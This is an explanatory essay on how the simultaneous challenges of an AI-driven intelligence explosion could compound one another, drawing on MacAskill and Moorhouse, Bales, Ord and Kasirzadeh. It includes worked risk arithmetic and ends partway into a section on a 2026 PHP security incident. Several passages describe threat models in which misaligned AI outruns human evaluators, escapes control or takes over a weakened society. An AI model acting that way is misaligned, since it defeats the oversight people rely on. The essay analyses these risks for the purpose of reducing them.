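# How the simultaneous challenges of an intelligence explosion could compound one another

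## What challenges would an intelligence explosion bring, and why together?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does so much of the research that AI and other technologies advance far faster than before. Much of the discussion concerns whether humans would keep control of the AI. Such rapid progress would probably also bring new weapons, new ways to seize power and hard moral questions about the AI systems themselves, all within a few years. These problems could make one another worse.

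Companies and states racing to develop AI fear falling behind, which tempts them to take less care. Some people therefore propose merging the leading projects into one, since a developer without rivals has less reason to cut corners. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, that a single project could leave an extremely powerful technology in very few hands. Judging the merger only by its effect on the race would miss this risk. Links like this one could make the problems compound, so that together they do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

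### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" for a development that forces consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions on society. Nuclear weapons were one in the last century. For an intelligence explosion they give a long list, which comes down to eight main dangers:

- AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of society against human wishes. The usual worry is misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Developers now rely on human evaluators to spot bad behaviour, and that check weakens once the systems do things the evaluators cannot follow.
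- Highly destructive technologies. AI could help people design pathogens that spread faster or resist treatment, and automated industry could multiply nuclear arsenals. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's reckoning, one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.
- Power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share or check. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order or change sides. An army and a civil service made of obedient AI would end that dependence.
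- Value lock-in. A group could make its values, or its rule, very hard to undo. No regime can be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could copy a loyal AI system unchanged for centuries.
- Digital minds, meaning AI systems whose welfare might matter morally. Nobody knows how to tell which systems these would be, and companies would have money riding on both answers: a companion that seems to have feelings sells well, while a worker that denies having any causes less trouble.
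- Space resources. Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Whoever reached the rest first could turn a brief technical lead into lasting dominance without attacking anybody.
- Competitive pressure. If a technology is dangerous but also speeds up growth, the country or company that takes the most shortcuts pulls ahead, and its more careful rivals lower their standards to keep up.
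- Epistemic disruption, a large change, for worse or better, in how people and institutions learn what is true and reason together. Cheap, tailored persuasion could spread falsehoods, or it could make people so wary that they ignore good advice too. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to help public reasoning on balance.

They also count opportunities as grand challenges, such as wealth that could make everyone rich if people shared it, and they allow for developments nobody has yet imagined.

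The categories overlap. A loyal robot army, for instance, belongs under both power concentration and value lock-in. The challenges also differ in kind, which matters more for how they compound. A takeover or an engineered pandemic could itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Competitive pressure and the harmful side of epistemic disruption are better described as risk factors, conditions that make catastrophes more likely.

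### Why they might arrive together

Humans could build drone swarms or mine asteroids without advanced AI, but probably over many decades, with time to deal with one development before the next. The argument that an intelligence explosion would bring these challenges close together is that faster research would cause all of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base this argument on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In March 2025 they estimated that AI research effort was on course to grow about 25-fold a year, because a model of given ability was becoming ten times cheaper to run each year while the hardware available for running models grew 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share, but once AI's contribution equals the human one, another year on the same trend would multiply the total about 13-fold.

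Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel get in one another's way. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century's worth of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade, close to a doubling every year. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing and AI gets no runaway boost from improving its own software, still yields a ten-million-fold increase, far above the required 10,000. However, the factor of ten for experiments is an assumption, and much of the conclusion depends on it.

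Robots could extend the acceleration to industry. If machines can do nearly all skilled physical work, factories can build more factories without waiting for human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even months. Some of the challenges depend on this industrial growth, because a large drone army or a nuclear arsenal a thousand times bigger requires manufacturing as well as invention.

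Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most because they need few slow experiments, while drug trials and high-energy physics would lag. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late. They suspect that the danger of people using AI to seize power comes earlier than the danger of AI seizing it, because AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping willing humans who already have some power. The challenges would come one after another, but close enough together that the same governments, and often the same office-holders, would face a new one while still negotiating over the last.

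### A century in a decade

To give a sense of the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had instead arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and the first astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

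The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, would last 31 hours in late 1928. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who persuaded a submarine captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo, would have less than an hour to persuade him.

If everything had sped up tenfold, including people's thinking, history would have followed the same course in a tenth of the time. The problems come from whatever does not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of the thought experiment, in which the century keeps its full length and all its new technology, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

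Institutions have fixed schedules as well. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would change as much in those 15 days as it previously did in five months.

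This comparison conveys the scale of the problem better than it predicts the outcome, since nobody can test how the 1962 crisis would have gone at ten times the speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a course chosen within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks", though this is one participant's judgement about one crisis. AI advisers might help leaders keep up, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, but leaders would still have to understand the advice, trust it and get others to agree. In the compressed decade, other emergencies would also compete with the missile crisis for the government's attention. Writers on "polycrisis" study this kind of overload. The term refers to several crises so entangled that they do more harm together than they would separately.

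### The pace in late 2026

Measurements show AI research skills improving fast, but forecasters disagree about how soon this progress will turn into an explosion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a November update that added much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and were getting harder to measure. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff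 considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America also reported. Earlier that month, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. That estimate was the biggest influence on *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind,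 expects progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026), he gave a chance of around 20% that an explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

### Earlier work on connected risks

The idea that AI risks worsen one another predates these forecasts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four sources: malicious use, AI races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AI that escapes human control. It discusses how these connect in about a page near the end.

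In one of their examples, a race pushes a company to save money on information security. One of its AI systems leaks, and someone with harmful aims gets hold of it. The race has given that person a dangerous tool, though it has not directly caused a disaster.

In another example, researchers at a company with weak safety practices mistake general improvements in AI for improvements in safety. Models advance faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. The faster progress also intensifies competition, so companies put even less effort into control, and eventually one of them releases a powerful system that nobody can control. A feedback loop like this is more worrying than a simple chain of events because a small initial problem can grow with each cycle.

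Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how one problem can make another more dangerous. A military AI race produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, so a loss of control that might otherwise have been survivable becomes far deadlier, perhaps existential.

Hendrycks and colleagues present these as imagined scenarios and put no probabilities on the links. A story in which a race leads to poor security, then to a leak, then to an attack is less likely than any one of its steps, however natural it sounds. But the connections are specific enough to investigate. Researchers could study whether companies under competitive pressure really spend less on security, or whether leaked models reach people who would misuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people trying to prevent existential catastrophe should pursue broad social and technical measures alongside narrow research on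 controlling AI.

The subject widened in 2025, when some papers treated AI risk as a polycrisis or as an accumulation of smaller harms, while MacAskill and Moorhouse added challenges that are not strictly about AI, such as the ownership of space resources, and focused on the speed of change. Speed matters even in older examples, such as the leaked system, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. At today's pace, a company might have months to discover the theft and warn others before anyone could turn the system into a weapon, and a legislature might have years to set security rules before the next generation of models. An intelligence explosion would shorten the time available for both responses.

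## What does it mean for one risk to compound another?

In the example of the leaked AI system, the race between companies makes an attack more likely, so slowing the race would also reduce the danger of an attack. Other problems arrive together only because they share a cause, and solving one would not help with the other. So we can't tell whether one danger makes another worse just from knowing that both are likely to appear in the same few years.

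### Five ways problems can be related

- A common cause. If many banks and hospitals run the same AI model, one flaw could bring them all down on the same day, although no failure causes another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish such simultaneous failures from failures that spread from one system to the next.
- One problem raises another's probability. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of automation that causes mass unemployment, which in turn leads to political instability.
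- One problem raises another's severity. A cyberattack on hospitals does not start an epidemic, but if it happens during one, more patients will die.
- A feedback loop. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, imagines disinformation damaging the way society functions, which raises unemployment. Unemployment leaves people alienated, and alienated people more readily believe disinformation.
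- Offsetting, where one problem makes another less harmful. Bales's example is a dramatic AI accident that leads governments to regulate AI carefully, which then prevents other harms.

Two problems can affect each other in opposite ways. A race makes AI accidents more likely, but a bad enough accident might frighten the competitors into slowing down. Whether the connection does harm on balance depends on which effect is stronger, and Bales does not try to settle this. The paper is about how things could go badly wrong, and Bales expects the harmful interactions to dominate in those cases.

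The danger of a feedback loop depends on how much harm each round adds compared with the round before. If each round adds half as much, the total never exceeds twice the initial harm. If each adds nine-tenths as much, the total approaches ten times the initial harm. If each adds at least as much, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Bales makes the same point without numbers, arguing that the loops to worry about are those that weaken slowly or not at all.

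### When is the whole worse than the sum?

Bales's criterion requires the joint harm to be much greater than the sum of the separate harms. Since nobody knows which harms will occur, the comparison uses expected harm, which weights each possible harm by its probability. It must also count each harm only once. If a cyberattack on hospitals causes extra deaths in an epidemic, it cannot count those deaths under both the attack and the epidemic.

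Problems that merely tend to happen together do not meet this criterion. Suppose three disasters each have a 10% chance of happening in the next decade. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which leaves a 27.1% chance of at least one. If they always happen together, the chance of at least one is only 10%. If they can never happen together, it is 30%. So correlation alone can make it less likely that any of them happens.

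The expected harm is the same in all three cases. If each disaster would kill a million people, each adds 100,000 expected deaths, for a total of 300,000. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, expected losses add up whether or not the events are independent. Correlation does change the worst case, which is three million deaths if the disasters always coincide and one million if they exclude one another.

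Risks compound when one disaster changes how much harm another does. The sum of their separate expected losses is then wrong. Suppose three simultaneous disasters would kill five million people because rescuers cannot be everywhere. If the three always coincide, expected deaths rise to 500,000, although the chance of any disaster is still only 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against estimating each loss in isolation and then adding up the results.

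Clustering can reduce the overall risk from existential catastrophes. Humanity can lose its long-term potential only once, so three such catastrophes at once are hardly worse than one. If each has a 10% chance, a 10% chance of all three together is much better than the 27.1% chance of at least one if they are independent. Clustering is most worrying for disasters that society could survive one at a time.

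### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord made the idea of a risk factor more precise in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His definition, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) summarises it, also covers conditions that weaken humanity's ability to respond to an existential catastrophe. Ord measures the size of a factor by imagining the world without it:

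contribution of a factor = chance of existential catastrophe with the factor at its present level − chance with the factor at its lowest achievable level

The formula covers severity as well as probability. A pandemic that would normally kill a tenth of humanity might end civilisation if governments were too disorganised to respond. This added severity appears in the formula as a higher chance of existential catastrophe.

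Ord's main example is war between great powers. In episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he guessed that removing all chance of such a war would cut existential risk over the next century by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than the whole risk from asteroids, even though he does not assume that the war itself would wipe out humanity. For climate change, he guessed a direct existential risk of about one in 1,000 and a contribution as a risk factor of between 0.1% and 1%. Ord acknowledges that these guesses are rough, as the tenfold range suggests.

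The contributions of different risk factors need not add up to the total risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% when companies are racing and have poor security, but only 2% if either problem goes away. Ending the race would remove eight percentage points, and so would fixing security. These contributions add up to 16 points, which is more than the total risk. The sum can also be too low. If either problem alone is enough to keep the risk at 10%, removing just one does not reduce it, so each contributes zero by Ord's formula. Adding up a table of every risk factor's contribution could therefore give a misleading total.

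### Why it matters whether the first problem is survivable

A problem that makes another more likely adds the most to total risk when society can survive the first problem. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Let problem A be a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks that spreads secret knowledge about making biological weapons, a connection that Bales suggests. Let B be an engineered pandemic that causes an existential catastrophe. A has a 20% chance of happening. B has a 10% chance if A does not happen and a 30% chance if it does. The overall chance of B is then:

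0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14, or 14%

If the cyberattacks (A) had no effect on the second risk, that risk would be 10% instead of 14%. Society can survive the cyberattacks themselves, so the total risk of existential catastrophe also rises from 10% to 14%. By Ord's formula, A contributes four percentage points.

If A is instead an AI takeover, which is itself an existential catastrophe, the same numbers give a 20% chance of a takeover. In the other 80% of cases there is a 10% chance of the pandemic, which adds eight percentage points. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 28%. It would be 28% even if a takeover had no effect on pandemics, because the connection raises the chance of a pandemic only in cases where an existential catastrophe has already happened.

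The chance of at least one existential catastrophe in each case is:

| | A is survivable | A is itself an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A has no effect on B | 10% | 28% |
| A raises B from 10% to 30% | 14% | 28% |
| A has the same effect, but half the chance of happening | 12% | 19% |

The bottom row shows the benefit of making A less likely. If A is survivable, halving its chance to 10% lowers the chance of B from 14% to 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 12%, which removes half of the four points A contributes. If A is itself a catastrophe, halving its chance lowers the total chance of catastrophe by nine points, but it would do the same if A and B were unrelated. AI takeover could therefore easily be the most important problem on the list without making the others much more likely.

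Many real problems fall between these two columns. A coup, for example, might produce a dictatorship that collapses after ten years or one that lasts for good. If half of all cases of A are existential catastrophes, the connection with B adds two percentage points instead of four, because it matters only in the half that society survives. The order of events also matters, since a coup in 2031 cannot have contributed to a pandemic in 2029.

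Survivable problems, such as competitive pressure and damaged public knowledge, could also keep doing damage for years. Suppose a race raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%. If the race lasts ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time rises from about 10% to about 26%.

### How could anyone measure an interaction?

Flood researchers already measure interactions of this kind. A storm can push the sea inland while its rain fills the rivers, so treating coastal and river floods as independent would underestimate how often they coincide. *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate* (2024) describes two approaches. If researchers have information only about the hazards, they estimate a joint distribution, such as the probability that the river and the sea both stay below given heights. If they also know about the drivers, such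 as the weather and the changing climate, they estimate the same probability given those conditions. The second approach helps to separate a common cause from a direct effect. If high rivers and high seas coincide only because of storms, then once a researcher knows how strong the storm is, knowing the height of the sea doesn't help them predict the height of the river. Even in this field, researchers find it hard to decide which events are drivers and which hazards are secondary.

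Nobody has a record of past intelligence explosions to analyse in this way. There are four substitutes, all of them weaker.

One method is conditional forecasting, in which forecasters estimate the chance of B if A happens and the chance of B if it does not. The difference between the two estimates can come from a common cause rather than from any effect of A. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, that A and B each have a 30% chance if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, and that A has no effect on B. A perfect forecaster would give B a 25% chance if A happens and about 19% if it does not, because A is a sign that progress is fast. Preventing A would leave the chance of B at 20%. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate estimates for fast and slow progress.

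Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because if A never happens, nobody learns whether the forecast for that case was any good. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay on Ord's chapter about comparing and combining risks, praises his mathematics but doubts the probabilities he puts into it. It argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and that unprecedented events offer few chances to learn from mistakes. If an intelligence explosion came soon, the five-year limit would matter less, but the lack of precedent would still matter just as much. The easiest questions to test are about small, early links, such as whether companies cut their safety testing after a rival releases a better model.

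Another approach is to ask experts how the risks are connected. The World Economic Forum's 2013 report on global risks collected experts' ratings of how likely each risk was, how strongly it would influence the others and how much it could damage the world economy. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) used these ratings to model quantitatively how one risk sets off another, including political and social risks that are hard to measure in any other way. But the model's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the ratings. The critique of Ord's chapter cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that specialists often predict political and economic events less accurately than simple rules do, and rating how strongly one event would influence another is surely no easier than predicting a single event.

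Historical cases provide evidence, but usually about only one part of a connection between risks. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to the government figure that Bales cites. This gives some idea of what an attack on hospitals can do, but not of how many more people would have died if it had happened during a pandemic. Past cases are even less informative when technology changes who can do harm, as an intelligence explosion could. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the fact that nobody did something terrible in the past is little comfort if a hundred times as many people as ever before gain the ability to do it.

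Experts can also miss a connection altogether. Ord notes that nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, but scientists did not identify nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. For nearly four decades, estimates of the harm from nuclear war left out what may be its deadliest effect. Researchers came across it partly by studying dust storms on Mars.

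Researchers can use simulations to explore connections that have no precedent. *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (2017) describes earlier models of failures spreading through power grids and communication networks. When two systems depend on each other, a small fraction of initial failures can cause catastrophic damage to both. The same paper argues that most quantitative risk models underestimate the worst economic crashes, natural disasters and terrorist attacks because they treat events as independent. These are the most solid findings about interactions, but they come from systems whose parts engineers can list. Nobody has mapped the links between disinformation, elections and AI regulation in comparable detail.

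Even a small doubt about whether two risks are independent can greatly raise the estimated chance that both occur. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a very low risk estimate is suspect if the argument behind it has a higher chance of containing a mistake than the estimate itself. Its test case was the risk of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The same reasoning applies to estimates that assume independence. If two disasters each have a 1% chance and are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that this assumption is wrong and that the two would always happen together. The chance of both rises to about six in 10,000, and about five of those six come from the possibility that the assumption is wrong.

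The numbers for the AI risks themselves are even weaker. Bales argues only that harmful interactions are plausible enough to deserve study, while Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly decline to estimate a probability of extinction. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of estimates of existential hazards, finds such work speculative, partly because the risks tend to arise where social, environmental and economic systems interact in ways that are hard to model. In the cyberattack example, A raised the chance of B to 30%. If the true figure were 15%, the total risk would be 11%, compared with 10% if the two were unconnected. If it were 60%, the total would be 20%. Nobody currently has data that could rule out either figure for a real pair of AI risks.

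## How could several problems at once overload society's ability to respond?

Two problems that don't directly affect each other can still make each other worse if they compete for the same response capacity, meaning the attention, money, expertise, trust and institutions that a society can use in a given time. For example, a health ministry has fewer people to spare for a chemical leak during an epidemic, even if the two are unrelated.

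Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a society can absorb 10 units of trouble a year, and that trouble does harm only above that limit. A problem of 6 units is harmless alone, but two in the same year make 12 units, which is 2 more than the society can absorb. Since neither problem would do harm alone, all of the harm comes from their overlap.

Timing can matter even more than size. Ten problems of 4 units each, arriving one a year, use less than half of the society's capacity of 10 units a year. If the same ten problems all arrive in one year, they require 40 units, and 30 go unmet.

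So far the limit has stayed at 10. Now suppose that each unit of unmet trouble destroys half a unit of the next year's capacity, because staff quit or the public stops listening, and that nobody has time to rebuild. With 12 units of trouble every year, capacity falls faster and faster:

| Year | Capacity | Trouble | Unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12 | 4.5 |
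| 4 | 5.3 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 12 | 10.1 |

If trouble dropped to 8 units in the second year, the remaining capacity of 9 would be enough to stop the decline. If it dropped to 8 units only in the fourth year, capacity would already be down to about 5 and would keep shrinking, even though society could easily have handled 8 units at the start.

Capacity isn't interchangeable, although these numbers treat it as if it were. A virologist can't negotiate an arms treaty, and responding to the theft of an AI model doesn't take up hospital beds. Simultaneous problems overload a society only where the responses need the same scarce resource. The resources most likely to run short are those needed for almost every large problem, such as a head of government's time, a slot in the legislature's calendar, or the public's willingness to follow official advice.

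The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well societies could withstand the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of capacity. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to absorb a shock and recover, adaptive capacity is the ability to plan for later shocks, and transformative capacity is the ability to change the system itself. The limit of 10 units describes coping capacity. Officials who spend all their working hours on coping have no time left to plan, so an overload this year can leave a society less ready for the next one.

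### A model of AI-driven polycrisis

Bales has worked out the fullest version of this argument as it applies to AI. In this version, AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will compound, and the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument's weight falls on the second claim. One could defend it link by link, but the eight dangers described at the start have 56 possible one-way links between them. Bales looks instead for harms that weaken society's response to problems in general, since any harm of that kind makes all the others worse. There are four ways this could happen:

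- A broken social contract. If AI raises unemployment and inequality, more people try to get into the elite, both to escape hardship and to share in its power. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from everyone else whom inequality has alienated. The unrest and coup attempts that follow weaken the state. Bales draws here on the work of Peter Turchin and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
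- Exhaustion. If AI helps small groups carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, governments and companies will spend a great deal on stopping them, and they can't spend it twice. Repeated disasters can also leave people defeatist.
- Insulated elites. The failure of a public hospital matters less to somebody who can pay for a private one. The people with the most power to act may therefore notice the damage late and have little reason to repair it. Jared Diamond has argued that this contributed to the collapse of some past societies.
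- Degraded knowledge. Disinformation would do its damage at a time when rapid change already makes it hard to stay informed. A society that can't agree on what is happening will struggle to agree on a response.

Only exhaustion is overload in the sense of the numerical example. The other three mostly stop a society from using capacity it still has. A rich country with an indifferent elite has plenty of money and engineers, but nobody directs them at the problem. So extra funding would relieve exhaustion but might do nothing about indifference.

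From there Bales sees three routes to existential catastrophe, and calls all of them speculative. In the first, power becomes extremely concentrated. A few people, companies or countries collect most of AI's benefits, and institutions are too weak or divided to stop them, for instance by enforcing monopoly law. In the second, humans lose control without any AI rebellion. Groups that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society while pursuing narrow interests or crude targets such as GDP. The third is AI takeover. A society in this condition is easier to seize, so a less capable AI system could succeed, and one that wanted power less could still judge the attempt worthwhile.

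On the first of these routes, Bales suggests, the state could weaken, a coup could succeed because of that weakness, and the new rulers could then use AI to build a much stronger state. That would explain how a loss of capacity could lead to a dictatorship with autonomous armies, which has more capacity than an ordinary state. Bales mentions a more direct consequence only in a footnote, which is that a society with less capacity would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, whether or not AI caused them.

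### What if change is too fast to follow?

Bales assumes that people can keep up with change, at least with AI tools and more agile institutions. The model excludes changes so radical that they happen within weeks, days or hours. It also starts in a world where no single actor dominates and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. An intelligence explosion could break all three assumptions. Bales replies that a period in which they hold might matter even if it is short, and that the catastrophes at the end of the model can themselves break the assumptions.

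MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of progress in a decade, a pace somewhere between Bales's world and the one the model excludes. Events would still take days or months, but institutions would have about a tenth of the time they are used to. Exhaustion gets worse at that pace, for the reason given in the ten-problem example. Knowledge probably degrades faster too, because what people learned last year is out of date. The effect on the broken social contract is less certain. Mass unemployment could bring crowds onto the streets quickly, but a class of frustrated would-be leaders takes longer to form and organise, and there might not be enough time. Elite insulation could even weaken, since a private hospital is poor protection against an engineered pandemic.

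Overload matters most when events move at an intermediate speed, so that problems pile up but a competent response could still change the result. If the decisive events took only an afternoon, governments could not respond in time even if they had nothing else to deal with. The outcome would depend on the defences people had set up beforehand and on what their AI systems did.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

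*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis matches a common picture in which the catastrophe has a single cause, a superintelligent system that escapes control and quickly overwhelms everyone. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, none of which has to be an existential threat by itself, gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

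The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 called MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals use household devices as entry points. Convincing fakes are so common that people no longer trust messages even from people they know. Many censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching.

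Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets already destabilized by manipulation, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order. AI systems that had made only minor errors fail badly in the unfamiliar conditions, and hospitals and communications fail with them. Governments absorbed in their own emergencies can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

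In polycrisis theory, a crisis occurs when a stress combines with a trigger. A stress is a pressure that builds slowly and makes a system less stable, and a trigger is a sudden event that pushes the system into crisis. Before the financial crisis of 2008, stress built up for years as banks bought opaque securities and became more exposed to one another's losses. The collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the distrust and inequality are stresses, and the attack on the grids is the trigger.

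The scheme also helps describe how trouble spreads from one system to another. One stress can weaken several systems, as an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. One trigger can set off several crises, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in energy and food. A crisis in one system can also add stress to another or set off a crisis there. Covid deepened inequality, and the money governments spent in response pushed up inflation. Overload would be a similar kind of connection, but the damage would spread through the response, as governments divert people and money to the first crisis and leave the second system less protected.

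An intelligence explosion would speed up the stresses as well as the triggers. This would weaken one of the more hopeful features of Kasirzadeh's account, that society partly recovers between shocks on the path to collapse. If shocks come closer together but recovery takes as long as before, society recovers less between them. The two hypotheses would also differ less, since fifteen years of accumulating damage might happen in two.

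The weakest step in the scenario is the last one, from terrible disruption to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity's prospects, but replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid as an example of how a regional crisis becomes global. Connection explains why the damage would spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and Covid itself reached nearly every country without causing anything like a collapse. The scenario also includes little defensive action in the years before 2040. It is a thought experiment with no probabilities attached, and Kasirzadeh proposes simulations to refine and test the hypothesis.

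### Capable institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies could keep working very well and still stop serving people, even without a takeover or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need human work. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers and cooperative officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, tend to be less answerable to them. If AI did most of the work and paid most of the tax, every state could become less answerable to its citizens.

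The economy, culture and the state sometimes correct one another now, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to reinforce one another's drift. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and the friendlier laws and attitudes that result bring in more profit. The tobacco industry spent its profits this way for decades. Competition also pushes all three systems the same way at the same time, so there may be no healthy one left to correct the others.

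Even a well-intentioned fix for one vulnerability can create another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people stop depending on employers and start depending on the state, which is now funded by AI companies and no longer depends on them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people, it gains power over what they can say and hear.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that could respond to problems but has little reason to, whereas an overloaded government wants to respond and can't. The two conditions could still make each other worse. Officials with too few staff for the emergencies they face can easily justify letting AI systems make decisions that people used to make, and they may never take those decisions back.

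Tobacco is also a counterexample. Governments restricted advertising and smoking in public places, so state and culture did correct the economy, though slowly. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments still needed the voters and workers whom smoking was killing. Nobody can test this directly, because no state has ever run without its people. Oil states come closest, but even they need human soldiers and officials.

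### Covid and disaster fatigue

Covid in Britain is good evidence that one emergency can use up the capacity that others need. The pandemic took up a great deal of government, medical and scientific effort, and at its peaks left the health system with little spare capacity, as Bales notes, citing a 2024 study of National Health Service hospitals by Fong and colleagues. The study's title lists what ran short: staff, space, systems and "stuff". A patient with a heart attack needed several of the same things as a patient with Covid.

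Covid is weaker evidence about several emergencies at once, because it was one very large problem. Like a single problem of 15 units in the numerical example, it would have exceeded the limit alone. To detect overload caused by problems coinciding, a researcher would have to compare places where a second, unrelated disaster struck during a Covid peak with places where a similar disaster struck at a quieter time.

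Less research supports the idea that capacity itself wears out. Bales cites two studies by Ingham and colleagues on disaster fatigue, in which a series of disasters undermines a community's resilience, including a case study of the Blue Mountains in New South Wales, Australia. Such fatigue would correspond to the falling capacity in the table, but an Australian district is very different from a national government, let alone several governments facing AI. Governments can relieve tired officials by rotating staff, and residents have no such relief, although a ministry has only one minister. Neither case shows how much each disaster reduces capacity, which determines whether a society recovers or spirals downwards.

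### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, defenders had very little time to deal with a problem that AI had helped create. Two flaws had been in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but these stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at Calif used AI to build working attacks. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, then spent months getting repairs to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October.

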